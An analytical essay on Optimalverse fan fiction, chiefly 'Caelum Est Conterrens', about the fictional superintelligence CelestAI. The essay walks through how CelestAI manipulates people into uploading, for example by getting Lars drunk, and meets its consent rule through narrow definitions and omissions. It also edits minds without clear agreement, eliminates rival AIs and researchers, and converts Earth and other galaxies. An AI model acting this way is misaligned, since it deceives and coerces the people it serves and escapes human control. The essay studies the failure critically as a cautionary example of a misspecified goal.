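# Chatoyance's Optimalverse fiction about a superintelligence that uploads humanity

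## The author, the original story and the AI called CelestAI

Chatoyance is the pen name of a fan-fiction writer who publishes on FimFiction, a website for stories based on the animated television series *My Little Pony: Friendship Is Magic*. Most of Chatoyance's fiction belongs to the Conversion Bureau, a shared fan-fiction setting in which a serum turns humans into ponies. The novel "Caelum Est Conterrens" (roughly, "Heaven is terrifying") is the work most relevant to readers interested in artificial intelligence. It is set in the world that another fan author, Iceman, invented for his novella "Friendship is Optimal". In that world, a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, persuades nearly everyone on Earth to give up their bodies and live as ponies inside a computer.

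The Conversion Bureau stories came first. TV Tropes, a reader-written encyclopedia of storytelling devices, puts them at more than 800,000 words and calls them possibly the most infamous branch of the setting. Its page is openly hostile, so its judgments deserve somewhat less weight, but it gives a fair idea of the stories' range. They include "27 Ounces", "Recombinant 63", "The 800 Year Promise", and a series of experiments labeled "New Universe", two of which involve artificial intelligence. According to the page, the early stories were mostly about everyday life, and later ones contained more and more social commentary. The first story probably appeared by early 2012, though that date is less certain than the order of events.

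Iceman posted "Friendship is Optimal" in November 2012, after members of an online rationalist community helped him edit it. Chatoyance's novel "Caelum Est Conterrens" seems to have followed within weeks. Readers who commented on its opening chapter already knew Iceman's story, had read Chatoyance's Conversion Bureau work and welcomed the author back. One looked forward to having the new book for winter break. These comments fit a start late in 2012.

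### From an online game to the end of the world

According to TV Tropes, "Friendship is Optimal" begins when Hasbro, the toy company behind My Little Pony, commissions an online game called Equestria Online from Hofvarpnir Studios to profit from the show's unexpected audience. The studio's chief executive, Hanna, is one of the world's leading experts on artificial intelligence. She was frightened when Loki, an AI she built for an earlier game, showed signs of wanting to take over the world before the studio shut it down. Hanna expects that someone will eventually build a dangerous AI by accident, and she wants a safe one in place before that happens. She builds CelestAI to run the pony game, giving it the appearance of the show's Princess Celestia and a single drive, to "satisfy values through friendship and ponies".

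The game comes out in 2011. CelestAI controls every character the players meet, and many players don't know this. One player, David, is lonely and has had no luck dating. He stands up for a shy pony, Butterscotch, when another character bullies her, and a romance develops.

CelestAI then invents uploading, which records a brain in enough detail to run the mind on a computer. The procedure irreversibly destroys the brain. The characters call it emigrating to Equestria, the pony world where the uploaded person wakes up, and CelestAI opens "Equestria Experience" centers. Many of the first to go are terminally ill. CelestAI persuades David to emigrate by talking to him about his failures with women, and he becomes a unicorn named Light Sparks. Butterscotch, until then controlled by the game, receives her own neural network and becomes a separate mind. CelestAI keeps most of Butterscotch's history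 but rewrites some of it, including the constant bullying.

Equestria is made up of many worlds, called shards. CelestAI builds each shard around one uploaded person or a group and fills it with ponies it has designed to suit them. In Light Sparks's shard there are about twenty mares to every stallion. Nobody ages, and an accident that would otherwise be fatal leads only to some pain and a trip to the hospital. A resident who wants to die permanently can do so only if CelestAI is convinced that death would satisfy that resident's values.

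Society outside the simulation breaks down as people leave, including those in essential but unrewarding jobs. Life gets worse for everyone who stays, which gives them a reason to leave too. CelestAI also removes its possible competitors. It deletes Hanna's research from every server it can find and persuades programmers with the relevant knowledge to emigrate. It destroys at least one rival AI, which a depressed programmer had made by accident and which was about to release a plague to force every human face into something like a smile.

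Within a few decades, humans are extinct. The last man on Earth never agrees to upload, and shortly after his death CelestAI begins to turn the planet into computing hardware, killing all remaining life on it. It then converts the rest of the Milky Way and sends copies of itself to other galaxies. In one of them it finds a six-limbed species that happens to fit its programmed definition of "human", so it persuades them to upload too. Other intelligent species do not fit the definition, and CelestAI breaks them down for material.

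### A goal that is nearly right

CelestAI is an optimizer, a system that picks whatever actions best achieve a fixed goal. Most of the plot follows from that definition. More computing power lets CelestAI satisfy more values more fully, and computers take matter to build, so it has a use for every planet. It gives no weight to anything its goal leaves out, including the lives of Earth's animals and of the aliens it destroys. It has no grudge against them, but it can use their atoms.

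CelestAI's perfect understanding of human morality doesn't help either, because the goal Hanna wrote refers only to values, friendship and ponies, not to what people think is right. CelestAI even maintains that its conduct is ethical by human standards, but doesn't specify whose.

The first part of her wording, satisfying values, is a much better goal than the obvious alternative of maximising pleasure. A pleasure-maximising AI could put everybody into permanent bliss and stop there. Value satisfaction means giving people what they care about, which may be difficult or even unpleasant. Light Sparks arrives in Equestria knowing how to walk as a pony because CelestAI has put that skill into his mind, but he has to learn magic from the beginning, almost certainly because he would value having learned it. The AI with the plague of smiles is a crude version of the opposite mistake, because it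 pursued an outward sign of happiness and would have achieved only that sign.

Satisfying people's values is not always clearly different from hedonism. CelestAI awards ponies "bits", a running score, and Light Sparks notices that an intellectual breakthrough has earned him four times as many as a particularly good round of sex. He wonders whether it has made him four times happier. If a person cares mostly about pleasure, satisfying their values looks just like hedonism. A deeper difficulty is that CelestAI can change what people value if they agree. Someone who has grown bored with immortality can have the boredom removed, and the goal as Hanna wrote it does not settle whether this satisfies a value or deletes one.

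The most visible damage comes from the last two words of CelestAI's goal, "and ponies." Hanna included them because she had a contract for a toy company's pony game, and that licensing requirement has become a condition on every human mind for hundreds of millions of years. Someone who loves climbing mountains may want to do it on two legs, with human hands, but a human climber, however happy, does nothing for the goal. CelestAI can offer this person a mountain to climb on hooves. It can also look for a compromise, as it does with food. Ponies are vegetarian, so it gives people who miss meat plants that taste of it. Or it can lead the climber to agree to an alteration that removes the wish for hands. It will never grant the wish as it stands. CelestAI also adjusts every new arrival to find ponies physically attractive, since otherwise the world would be full of frustrated people.

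Removing "and ponies" from CelestAI's goal would have kept humans from being turned into ponies, but it would not have saved the aliens, whose fate depends on how Hanna defined a human and on her failure to limit what CelestAI may do to everything else. The story is a useful illustration because a designer could remove the silly clause, feel relieved, and still have written a goal that leads an AI to consume galaxies. TV Tropes notes that Hanna was rich enough to build any AI she thought necessary, but tunnel vision kept her working on the one she had a contract for. It also reports hints in the text that she mostly knew what would happen and chose it as the best available outcome before someone else could build an AI.

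Eldraeverse's *Friendship is Optimal* (2016), a post about the novella on a science-fiction setting's website, treats the story as a perfect example of getting a superintelligence only very slightly wrong. Most of humanity survives as minds recognisably continuous with their former selves and gets what it values, which is extremely lucky by the standards of people who build a superintelligence by accident. The post also calls it horrifying that CelestAI creates minds to serve other minds' wishes without first checking whether those wishes are sane or decent. Iceman's statement outside the story that CelestAI gives the ponies it creates the same weight as humans partly answers this objection, since it means Butterscotch's values count as much as David's, though CelestAI chose Butterscotch's values with David in mind.

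### The consent rule

Hanna put one restriction on CelestAI that looks strong. It may not upload people without their consent or coerce them into consenting. The same applies to altering their minds after uploading. The person must agree, in speech or in writing, and must want the change at some fundamental level.

CelestAI does follow this rule. The last man on Earth dies unuploaded, although CelestAI can take apart a planet and could have taken him by force. But the rule requires much less than what most people mean by consent. A person only has to say the right words, and doesn't have to understand what uploading involves or be in a fit state to decide. "Coercion" also has a programmed definition, which doesn't cover arranging someone's life so that agreeing becomes the natural thing to do. CelestAI rarely lies outright, because people who caught it lying would stop trusting it, but it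 leaves things out and chooses its words very carefully.

Lars is an example of this. He has made a lot of money from Equestria Online, and despite serious misgivings he went along with the plan to sell emigration because it would make him more money and he could take the credit. He thinks the ponies are girly and does not want to become one. But each person who emigrates is one fewer to buy from or sell to, so his fortune buys less and less. He complains that there is no point in having all this money if he cannot spend it on making himself happy. By the time CelestAI turns its attention to him, the business that made him rich has removed most of his reasons to stay.

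CelestAI then manoeuvres him into coming to one of the centers to talk. It addresses him by the pony name it has chosen for him, Hoppy Times, which makes him furious. He gets drunk on one of its virtual beers, and the story suggests that CelestAI has put a large amount of alcohol into his bloodstream. When he objects that manipulating events until people give in is coercion, CelestAI explains that it isn't coercion by the definition in its program. He agrees to upload. His agreement counts under Hanna's rule, although most legal and ethical systems would void a drunk man's consent to an irreversible procedure, especially if the other party had got him drunk.

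The sequel is worse in a way, because Hoppy Times is sober by then. He has a miserable first month as a pony. He learns that CelestAI could have altered him to enjoy it, but that he would have refused if offered this at the start. He asks why it did not set things up so that he would come to want the change himself. CelestAI stares at him, and he realises that it did, by letting him have the bad month. He asks for the alteration, gets it, and from then on spends most of his time drinking and having sex in a shard with nearly a hundred mares to each stallion.

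Lars's shallowness does not fully explain this. He represents the ordinary person who cares about money and status, but David, who cares about different things, also goes just as CelestAI intends after a conversation about girls. TV Tropes' *YMMV / Friendship is Optimal*, a companion page on readers' reactions, concludes more generally that an intelligence with that much knowledge of psychology and that much influence over the outside world could arrange events so that almost anyone would agree. If that is right, a person's consent is very weak evidence that uploading was good for them, and mostly shows that CelestAI has finished persuading them. The man who held out is some evidence that it could not persuade everyone, but he is one man out of billions, and his refusal only kept the planet intact until he died.

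### Other authors move in

Iceman wrote only one story and gave other people permission to write their own. The whole body of work became known as the Optimalverse. A group on FimFiction collects the stories, and a set of "Rules of the Optimalverse" fills in points that the novella left open. Some of the stories also fill gaps in Iceman's account. According to TV Tropes' *Fanfic / Friendship Is Optimal*, Defoloce's "Always Say No" takes place when civilization has almost collapsed, and CelestAI recruits a former soldier, Greg, to reach people who are now willing to upload.

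By 2019 there was enough Optimalverse fiction for an anthology, which took two years to produce. Ponyfeather Publishing (2021), a small press for pony fiction, asked Iceman and the FimFiction group which stories were most important to the setting. Nearly all of them were novels, too long to share a volume. Readers named "Caelum Est Conterrens" as one of the most important stories, but the anthology, "Badge Granted", does not include it. The book has fifteen works by fifteen authors and runs to more than 700 pages.

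Chatoyance started writing in the setting when it contained little besides the original story. In the comments on the first chapter, one reader who had been thinking of writing an Optimalverse story feared that it would now look silly in comparison. Another worried that Chatoyance would change CelestAI's personality to suit the plot. Iceman replied that he shared the worry but could accept a CelestAI that talked differently, as long as it followed its programming to the logical conclusion. He added that it ought to speak differently to different people anyway, and that critics were right that it had not done so in his own story. A third reader thought the new novel filled a gap in the original, which had little about how an ordinary player gets drawn in enough to consider emigrating. Chatoyance's ordinary player is Síofra, a middle-aged woman who loves the game and does not know whether to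 trust the intelligence that runs it.

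## "Caelum Est Conterrens": persuading, uploading and altering one woman

Síofra Aisling is forty-six, lives in Berlin and hates her job and her coworkers. By the tenth chapter of the novel, she is a red-maned pony named Lavender Rhapsody, and her human body has been turned into bagged garden compost. In the story's introductory summary, Chatoyance asks whether Síofra can hope to understand what permanent emigration means and, more importantly, whether she can trust CelestAI. The two questions are hard to separate because CelestAI invented uploading and runs every center that offers it, so Síofra has almost nobody else to ask.

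Chatoyance first posted the Latin title with the wrong form of the participle, and a commenter explained that "caelum" (heaven) is neuter and needs a different ending. Chatoyance, who admitted to rusty Latin, then wondered whether the verb should go last. The commenter thought either order would do, but leaving "est" in the middle kept the echo of *Friendship Is Magic*. The title means "Heaven is terrifying", a grim variation on the cartoon's name. In chapter 10, Lavender eats well, laughs a good deal and goes to bed to a lullaby, so terror seems an odd word for her heaven. The fear in that chapter is mostly Síofra's, from before she emigrated, and that of readers, who see what CelestAI does to her in between.

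### A game that gets her name right

The early chapters follow Síofra and her new PonyPad, the console on which people play Equestria Online. Chatoyance works part of its user manual into the prose. The game has no in-app purchases. It also has a pause button, which surprised readers because an online game can't normally stop for one player. Chatoyance explained that the button affects only the player's own character, which becomes untouchable, like a ghost, while the world carries on, so a player can go to the bathroom in the middle of a crisis without worrying. One reader replied that the danger of leaving a character unattended was part of the fun, and supposed that a PonyPad made for a player who felt that way wouldn't have the button.

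That reader had understood CelestAI quite well. The conveniences are real, and a tired middle-aged player would be right to like them. But a company that wants her money has a reason to annoy her into buying things, whereas CelestAI ultimately wants her mind, so it has reason to make the game as pleasant as it can. She can therefore learn very little from her enjoyment about whether to trust CelestAI.

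When the game first speaks to her, it correctly pronounces "Síofra", an Irish name (roughly "SHEE-fra") that most strangers would get wrong from the spelling. Some readers found this sinister, though it is also good manners. Later CelestAI tells her to go to bed. An ordinary game company would probably let her play until three in the morning, so this looks like concern for her, and it may be. But CelestAI also loses nothing by sending her to bed, because it hopes to keep her for a very long time and one night's sleep makes no difference to that.

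Síofra's life outside the game is going badly. Her counters are full of ramen and she is struggling at work. One reader could not tell whether this started before or after she got the PonyPad. If it started before, CelestAI offered an unhappy woman something better, but if it started afterwards, the game helped cause the unhappiness that emigration would cure, much as the emigration business emptied Lars's world of things to buy. The wider world also gives her little reason to stay. TV Tropes' *The Chatoverse*, a hostile page mainly about the Conversion Bureau stories, quotes the novel's description of the 2011 Fukushima accident as "a nightmare disaster that would murder people for hundreds of years". That goes far beyond what health studies of the accident have found, but it suits a story in which leaving Earth has to look attractive.

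As Iceman had expected, CelestAI suits its manner to Síofra. It gave Lars a drink and David a talk about girls, but with Síofra it acts like a mother. In chapter 10 it wakes her in a mother's voice, taps her nose with its own, grooms her mane, praises her courage and tucks her in. When it offers to sing, part of her is embarrassed, but she nods because she really wants it to. It also asks if something is troubling her, although it monitors her every thought. Lavender finds this strange and wonders whether the asking satisfies a value. It very likely does, since most people would rather be asked about their worries than have someone recite them.

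### Ten hours in the chair

Chapter 10 of *Caelum Est Conterrens* opens when Síofra's upload is nearly over. A thick silver cable runs into a hole in the top of her skull, where a flash of heat has burned off the hair and skin to leave a sterile surface. Inside, billions of tiny tubes have replaced her brain and spinal cord. Each tube has a ring of much finer wires at its tip, which branch and grow along the nerve cells until they reach a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, and record it. The tubes then remove the debris.

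Each wire consists of simple molecular machines that follow simple rules, but together the wires come to imitate the form and function of the living cells. After ten hours, an extremely detailed metal sculpture of her brain has replaced the original.

The story's term for what remains in the chair is an "empty". It goes into a chamber that cools it below 70 kelvins (about −200°C) and shatters it into fine powder. After the powder warms, the machinery sifts out the metal for reuse and adds the rest to bags of compost sold under the Celestial Gardeners brand, which has an excellent reputation. Chatoyance describes all this in the cheerful tone of a factory tour, before Lavender has opened her eyes. The description fits whether CelestAI has moved Síofra safely elsewhere and is sensibly reusing leftover matter, or has killed her and is selling her remains to gardeners.

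Lavender's new home is several kilometres under Europe. Silver roots bore through the rock for minerals and feed billions of dense computing nodes, which draw power from the heat further down. Equestria and Celestia are both spread across all of this machinery, so Lavender's world, her closest confidante and the judge of what she values are one system.

The chapter is inconsistent about how many minds live there. It first gives more than a hundred billion, and a paragraph later more than a hundred million "human level minds" in over three million shards. The larger figure can't include lesser creatures, because Chatoyance describes the created ponies as equal to the emigrants in every respect, so one number is probably a mistake. It is clearer that ponies created by CelestAI far outnumber those who were once human.

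### Changes made before she wakes

CelestAI throws away most of the recording, because most of what is in a human brain is the same in everyone, and storing it again for each emigrant would waste memory. Chatoyance compares this common part to a computer's operating system. CelestAI has written a single improved version, "Human.OS", without the errors and dead ends that evolution left behind. The much smaller part that makes Lavender different from other people runs on top of it, and CelestAI has optimised and repaired that too.

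As a child, Síofra rode her bicycle down a flight of stairs, hit her head on the lowest step and lost half her sense of smell. CelestAI restores it and undoes the effects of tiny strokes and forgotten bumps. It also reverses ordinary ageing. It tells her that by maturity people lose more than half their taste buds and nearly as much of their sense of smell. Lunch and dinner become the most intense experiences of Lavender's life, and she is slightly upset to learn that food was much like this when she was small.

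She also wakes knowing how to use a pony's body. When a stallion named Thunder Steed embraces her, she lays her neck across his back as ponies do, without having learned it. She wonders how her hooves can feel so natural, and CelestAI answers the thought. It says she would not value having to learn to walk like a newborn, so "I took care of all such issues before I awakened you."

Hanna's rule requires a separate agreement for changes to an uploaded mind, and Lavender gives none in chapter 10. CelestAI explains the changes by predicting what she would value, but even an accurate prediction isn't consent. CelestAI might argue that asking to emigrate includes asking for the standard repairs, which it makes to every mind. It might also argue that a recording that isn't running yet is not yet someone whose agreement it needs. Its programmed definitions tend to allow readings like this second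 one.

Some of the changes hardly seem to need separate consent. Surgeons treat unconscious patients on the assumption that they would want it, and few people would refuse to have their sense of smell restored. Replacing everything that Lavender has in common with other humans is a much larger step, because it includes fear, appetite and attachment, which are a large part of what it is like to be any one person. CelestAI alone decides which of these features count as flaws. A deaf person who did not regard deafness as an injury would have a good reason to ask about the standard repairs before sitting in the chair.

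The story also hints at changes that nobody mentions. Thunder Steed's scent makes Lavender's heart beat faster, "though she knew not why". Constant surveillance of her thoughts, oddly, doesn't feel threatening. She struggled over the decision to emigrate, and now she is deeply ashamed of having made such a fuss. Relief and a wonderful day might explain the last two, but so might CelestAI's new Human.OS, and Lavender has no way to tell. She now believes that Celestia can only do good things, "or at least satisfying things", but her belief is poor evidence that Celestia can be trusted, because she formed it with a mind that CelestAI had rebuilt.

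Lavender's way is far kinder than the miserable month that led Lars to ask for his alteration, and most people would choose it. But that month did give Lars a chance to say no.

### The minutes she has lost

At bedtime Lavender cannot remember agreeing to emigrate. She recalls walking past the plastic statue of Pinkie Pie, one of the show's characters, outside the center, and then only faintly the chair and "something about having no money". CelestAI tells her that memories of the last few minutes seldom survive because the brain has no time to consolidate them. This is reasonable biology, since people who are knocked unconscious often lose the minutes before the blow for much the same reason. CelestAI can't tell her what she was thinking either, because it was not yet connected to her mind.

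She asks whether she said anything. CelestAI says that she did not and was very quiet, then adds that she stated her wish to emigrate "in a clear and firm voice". The two answers don't quite agree, though CelestAI presumably means that she said nothing else. It is strange that CelestAI mentions the one sentence that made the procedure permissible almost as an afterthought. It describes her courage in more detail, saying that she took deep breaths, that her heart was beating fast, and that she did not clutch the arms of the chair as some people do.

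She very probably did say it, since Hanna's rule required it and CelestAI seldom lies outright. But CelestAI is the only witness, wanted her to agree, and edited her memories before she woke. Even a firm voice would not establish much, because people can say firmly what they don't understand. Lavender would need to know what she believed was about to happen and what CelestAI had just told her, but she no longer remembers either.

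The fragment about money could be a remark about the price, or it could mean that Síofra had run out of money and had little left to stay for. If the second reading is right, her position was closer to Lars's than her clear voice suggests. Lavender does not ask about it, and Chatoyance does not settle the question in the chapter.

### "Am I still me?"

Lavender then asks whether she is still herself. CelestAI laughs and asks her name, and then the name she used before. She gives both, along with her age and her opinion of her job, and says she has been checking her memories all day. "You remember your own life do you?" asks CelestAI, in a tone that sounds mocking to her, and then tells her that she has just answered her own question. This convinces Lavender that she is not a copy, a "P-Zombie" (an imaginary being from philosophy that behaves exactly like a person but feels nothing), or a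 "Chinese Room" (John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding a word).

The argument is that Lavender must be Síofra because she remembers Síofra's life from the inside, and whoever remembers a life from the inside is the person who lived it. The problem is the second premise. Suppose CelestAI had started the same recording twice, in two shards. Two ponies would wake in two castles, each would remember the bicycle and the stairs, and each would pass the bedtime test. They could not both be the one woman who sat down in Berlin, since they are two different ponies. Or suppose the wires had recorded her brain without destroying it. Síofra would have got up and gone home, and the pony in Canterlot would have given exactly the same answers. Lavender would therefore be expected to have the same memories whether Síofra survived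 or died and CelestAI made a copy of her.

Memories can also be false. In Iceman's novella, CelestAI rewrote parts of Butterscotch's past, and Butterscotch could presumably describe the altered version as confidently as Lavender describes her own past.

Lavender has better reason to deny that she is a zombie. She smells the bedclothes and feels her tail tickle her hocks, and Chatoyance narrates these sensations from Lavender's point of view, so the reader knows she is conscious. A friend in Berlin who only heard her talk would not know this, because a zombie would say the same things. But even if Lavender is conscious, she could be a copy.

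The best reply on CelestAI's behalf is that survival never amounted to more than this. John Locke tied being the same person to consciousness and memory, and Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is that memory and character continue, however that happens. On Parfit's view, "which one is really her?" is a poor question to ask about the two ponies, because each would have everything worth wanting from survival. There is only one Lavender, and she remembers being Síofra and cares about what Síofra cared about, so anyone who insists that Síofra died can't identify what was lost. People already assume that they survive each night's sleep, though they are conscious of very little during it.

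The wires take over from her brain bit by bit, but the metal brain they form doesn't become Lavender. The machinery sifts it out of the powder and reuses it, and an edited version of the information it collected wakes up in Canterlot. Many people find gradual replacement less alarming than copying, but she still has to rely on the view that the pattern is enough for her to survive.

If that view is right, the alterations matter more, because someone who survives through her memory and character survives less completely when someone else revises her character. CelestAI tested only Lavender's memory. To test her character, Lavender would need to talk to someone who knew Síofra well and whom CelestAI had neither designed nor altered, and there is no such person in the castle. Síofra is an Irish word for a changeling, the substitute that fairies leave behind when they steal a child, though the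 author may simply have liked the name.

### "I do not judge, Lavender, I provide"

Lavender learns that ponies can have foals and worries that hers might be other emigrants. CelestAI promises that her children would be entirely new beings, but says that some humans have chosen to arrive in Equestria by being born to someone. Lavender cannot see why anyone would want that. CelestAI replies that some people's childhoods ruined their lives, and adds the chapter's best-known sentiment: "I do not judge, Lavender, I provide."

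The answer is appealing because a person with a terrible childhood can have another one without justifying the request to a committee. But nobody asks whether a second childhood would be good for that person. TV Tropes describes the CelestAI of the original novella as incapable of morally judging anyone, so its generosity may not be a virtue it has cultivated. It would provide for Lars's drinking just as willingly. The claim also isn't strictly true, since CelestAI has decided which parts of the human brain are mistakes and provides nothing that doesn't involve ponies.

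Chatoyance is similarly careful about whether CelestAI loves its ponies. The narrator explains that it does, if love is the act of caring for others' needs and safety and putting them before oneself. This definition covers only conduct, so an optimizer could meet it perfectly without feeling anything.

The most common kind of shard mixes emigrants with ponies that CelestAI has created to satisfy their values, and whose own values are satisfied in return. Thunder Steed and the castle maid Limeade, who were evidently Lavender's friends before she emigrated, are almost certainly created ponies. Limeade weeps with happiness when Lavender wakes. Thunder Steed tells Lavender that his world is complete, and by the evening the two have kissed.

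Nobody in this arrangement is suffering, and Thunder Steed's joy is as real as Lavender's. No child chooses the wishes it is born with either, but human parents don't design a son to fall in love with a particular woman who will arrive later. Hanna's rule gives Lavender a weak say over what happens to her mind. Thunder Steed had no say in what he would want, because CelestAI decided it before he existed.

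If he needs Lavender's affection and his values count, CelestAI has a second reason to make sure she returns it. Her heart was racing at his scent before she had properly looked at him, though she might have fallen for him without CelestAI's influence. If she had turned him down, CelestAI would have had to leave him unhappy, find him someone else or get one of them to change.

Limeade is better evidence that the created ponies have lives of their own. She has a charming boyfriend, a film actor named Rhubarb Grommish, who seems to have been doing fine before Lavender first meets him that evening.

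## The Conversion Bureau stories and the author's own statements

CelestAI is the second Celestia to empty the Earth in Chatoyance's fiction. The first is a living goddess in the Conversion Bureau, a setting that a fan author called Blaze began in 2011. According to *The Conversion Bureau*, an article on Fanlore, a wiki about fan works, Blaze's original story is about a young man named Ethan who wants to become a pony while Equestria's borders spread across an Earth that already suffers from pollution and plague. The magic at the border harms humans, so people must change species or die. Blaze wanted to explain why the cartoon has no humans in a way that was less grim than a nuclear war or the like. Readers objected that the choice in the story was an ultimatum, and some called it genocide. Blaze denied hating humanity, lost interest and stopped after four chapters.

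### Two deadlines

Chatoyance kept the ultimatum and built a much larger world around it. According to TV Tropes, 600 families control the corporation that governs the planet, only 2 percent of people have jobs, and machines make all the food from waste. Then Equestria appears in the Pacific. Chatoyance's website introduces the stories with the premise that an alien universe is rapidly absorbing the Earth, that seven years remain, and that humans can escape only by turning into that universe's native life.

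In Chatoyance's *Recombinant 63*, the Earth is already dying. A scientist discovers that humanity has used up nearly all the energy and materials it can feasibly extract. The best estimates give the species about two more generations without Equestria.

These are separate disasters, and the case for Celestia depends on which one a reader has in mind. Humans caused the slow one, and most living adults could have grown old despite it. The fast one is Equestria's expansion, which forces a healthy thirty-year-old to choose now. Fanlore describes Celestia's offer as a lifeboat, which fits if she can't stop the expansion. If she can, she is also causing the danger that people need to escape. The Human Liberation Front, an armed movement that kills ponies, believes that she planned the takeover. TV Tropes reports that the Front has no evidence for this but turns out to be right.

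In "The 800 Year Promise", as TV Tropes summarises it, the conversion of humanity originates in a promise Celestia makes to a medieval English peasant named Willelmus, who asks her to give humans souls, an afterlife and salvation. Centuries later she appears to each of the 600 or so most powerful people on Earth in a form that only that person can see, and badgers them day and night, even in their dreams, until they agree to meet. Her mandate to convert nineteen billion people seems to rest only on the peasant's request and the cooperation of these exhausted leaders. Ordinary people can choose only between conversion and death, whereas CelestAI needs consent from each person it uploads, however it obtains that consent.

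### What the scientist learns about Celestia

Much of "Recombinant 63" is the journal of this scientist, who works on Project Bucephalus, the secret effort to develop the conversion serum. In the ninth chapter, which appears under the series title *The Conversion Bureau*, the scientist spends fifteen hours studying recordings made by two robots that toured Equestria. Four unicorns went with each robot and took turns keeping it inside a bubble, because Equestria's physics would otherwise have destroyed it. One robot filmed a village with no sign of poverty, where a pony made a sprout grow into a flowering plant in five minutes and then ate the blossom.

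The other robot filmed Celestia raising the sun. The sun rose exactly as she did, the air warmed only after it appeared, and the glow around her matched its light. The robot's other instruments did not register her. The scientist, who had always believed that gods were "the delusions of fools", was badly shaken.

Late at night, unobserved, the scientist also recovers part of an erased interview with Celestia. In it, Celestia says that magic is the source of all life and that a mind without it only seems to be alive. She tells her listeners, probably the corporate elite, "You are not living beings, but only shadows of life without meaning." She says death will dissolve them completely, so she offers conversion out of compassion and begs them to help her save the species.

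Raising the sun proves that Celestia is immensely powerful, but not that she is right about human souls or truthful about her motives. The scientist moves rather quickly from accepting her power to accepting her claims, and by the end of the entry is ready to support the project if there is any chance of something better than "a dead, mechanical universe". The laboratory provides a little more evidence. The unicorn medic there detects a quality in Equestrian tissue, which the humans translate as "thickness", that ordinary human tissue lacks. But the humans can't measure it themselves.

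TV Tropes treats it as a fact of the setting that humans have no souls and that ponies eventually reincarnate. This gives Celestia a much better argument than CelestAI ever has. If only those who convert can survive death, then refusing the serum may be a terrible mistake, and someone who forces it on a stranger could claim to be saving that person's life.

It also makes secrecy much harder to excuse. The Worldgovernment's propaganda ministry keeps Celestia's divine role out of the news, and the public does not know how near the planet is to collapse, so people choose without the two facts that matter most. Humans are mostly to blame for this, since Celestia states her role openly and the ministry suppresses it, whereas CelestAI decides for itself what to leave out.

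### How the serum works

The serum consists of nanobots, microscopic machines that carry Equestrian spells and rebuild the body cell by cell. The first difficulty is that human cells contain mitochondria, which release energy from food and carry their own genes, while Equestrian cells have nothing like them. The scientist proposes adding those genes to the main human genome, so that the nanobots have only one set of genes to deal with. Another team strips human DNA down to a working minimum. A baby with this genome would die within about three days, but a person being converted only has to survive for half an hour.

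CelestAI replaces Lavender's human brain functions with a cleaner version of its own, which reflects the same idea that evolution's results are messy and a designer can do better. In "Recombinant 63", human scientists do much of the redesign and are proud of it.

They test each version on living body parts from a factory, and later on whole bodies assembled from those parts. They can't solve the problem of the brain until the elderly unicorns downstairs give them a solution from Princess Luna, Celestia's sister. The twentieth attempt turns a body nicknamed Patchwork Bob into a bright pink mare with no brain activity, who dies within hours. The twenty-second turns another body into a healthy blue pegasus. The scientist cheerfully notes that this body's brain even has a few wrinkles. The project's superiors then have the pegasus killed for dissection.

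When the medic examines the pink mare, he stops, lays a hoof on her side, and speaks the words that Equestrians say when a pony dies. Then he quits the project. The scientist, who has been calling the mare a mass of cells, cries when the medic translates the words.

His grief fits awkwardly with Celestia's account of life, because he mourns the body as one of his own people even though nobody has ever been conscious in it. The scientists around him think, joke and worry, but on Celestia's account they are shadows. If magic matters that much more than thought, it isn't obvious why a thinking human should want to count as alive on those terms. The afterlife, if there is one, is a better reason to convert.

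### A calmer mind

CelestAI alters people's minds, by its own account to satisfy their values. Conversion also alters minds, but perhaps for somebody else's benefit. According to Tropedia's *The Conversion Bureau*, a page on an older and equally hostile offshoot of TV Tropes, converts across the setting usually keep all their memories and become much more inclined towards happiness, non-violence and company. Fanlore gives a harsher account of Chatoyance's version, in which a serum removes negative thoughts and makes all converts pansexual and unwaveringly loyal to Celestia.

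Midnight Shadow, an admirer, offered an explanation while talking with readers in the comments on *The New Conversion Bureau Compilation Post*, a list of new stories from early 2012. On this reading of "The 800 Year Promise", Celestia and Luna spent a thousand years of madness learning to control their thoughts, because a stray whim could kill everyone. The ponies in effect staff a private asylum for the two dangerous goddesses, whom they keep calm with their kindness. Humans have a far greater range of rage and misery and might set off a catastrophe, so the serum makes them safe to have around, and even takes away their ability to swear.

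Midnight Shadow admired the idea partly because it is horrible, and thought the Human Liberation Front had good cause for its anger. This is a fellow author's interpretation, not a statement by Chatoyance. If it is right, a convert's pleasant temperament is a condition of entry. Someone could reasonably accept that condition to stay alive, as people accept quarantine, but calling it a cure would mislead them.

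"Going Pony" shows the change from outside. Midnight Shadow's post lists it as the transcript of recordings a young woman makes for the Worldgovernment as she goes through a Conversion Bureau and begins life as a pony. Her viewers can watch the human and then the pony and judge the difference for themselves. Síofra had no such record, and Lavender could compare herself only with memories that CelestAI had handled. The Worldgovernment presumably wants the recordings to encourage others, so a viewer might wonder what it would have done with an unfavorable one.

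Memory also matters in "Teacup: Down on the Farm", where a convert named Teacup regrets remembering her hard life on Earth. Others warn her that such memories have value, but she has them erased anyway and learns by the end that they were right. The story comes closer to defending the human past than the setting's reputation would suggest.

### People who refuse

In Iceman's story, the last man on Earth refuses CelestAI and dies human. In the Conversion Bureau stories, Equestria's border will kill anyone who is still human when it reaches them. Before then, a group called Ponification for Earth's Rebirth (PER) may convert them against their will, sometimes with squirt guns full of serum. PER's members are the heroes of one of Chatoyance's stories.

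Another of Chatoyance's *Conversion Bureau* stories introduces Ronald Chua, the last police officer in two universes. The Worldgovernment, which merged ordinary police into the military long before, has declared him a Living Planetary Cultural Heritage Treasure. TV Tropes describes what is apparently the same story, in which the officer has to untangle a shooting, a forced conversion and several conflicting testimonies. He briefly considers solving the case, then sides with the PER pony and converts everyone involved with a potion bomb. The ending works as a joke about detective stories, but the officer has also forcibly converted a group of witnesses, just as one of the suspects converted a single victim.

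"The Reasonably Adamant Down With Celestia Newfoal Society!" deals with the victims of conversion. Several of the society's members did not choose to become newfoals, as recently converted humans are called, and they resent Celestia for it. PER converted one woman in her sleep. TV Tropes complains that Chatoyance makes the members incompetent whiners and treats them kindly only after they decide they were wrong. Many readers sympathised with them anyway, which seems right, because a person can enjoy a new life and still object to how it began.

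Like Lavender's trust in CelestAI, their change of heart comes from altered minds, so it is weak evidence that PER did them a favour. It is still some evidence, because these newfoals stay angry for most of a story, and the society could not have existed if the serum simply produced loyalty, as Fanlore's account has it. In "Operation HLF Life", however, a whole fort of Front fighters wakes up from conversion and cheerfully obeys the attackers. The two stories are hard to reconcile unless the serum's effect varies a great deal from person to person.

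### What Luna keeps

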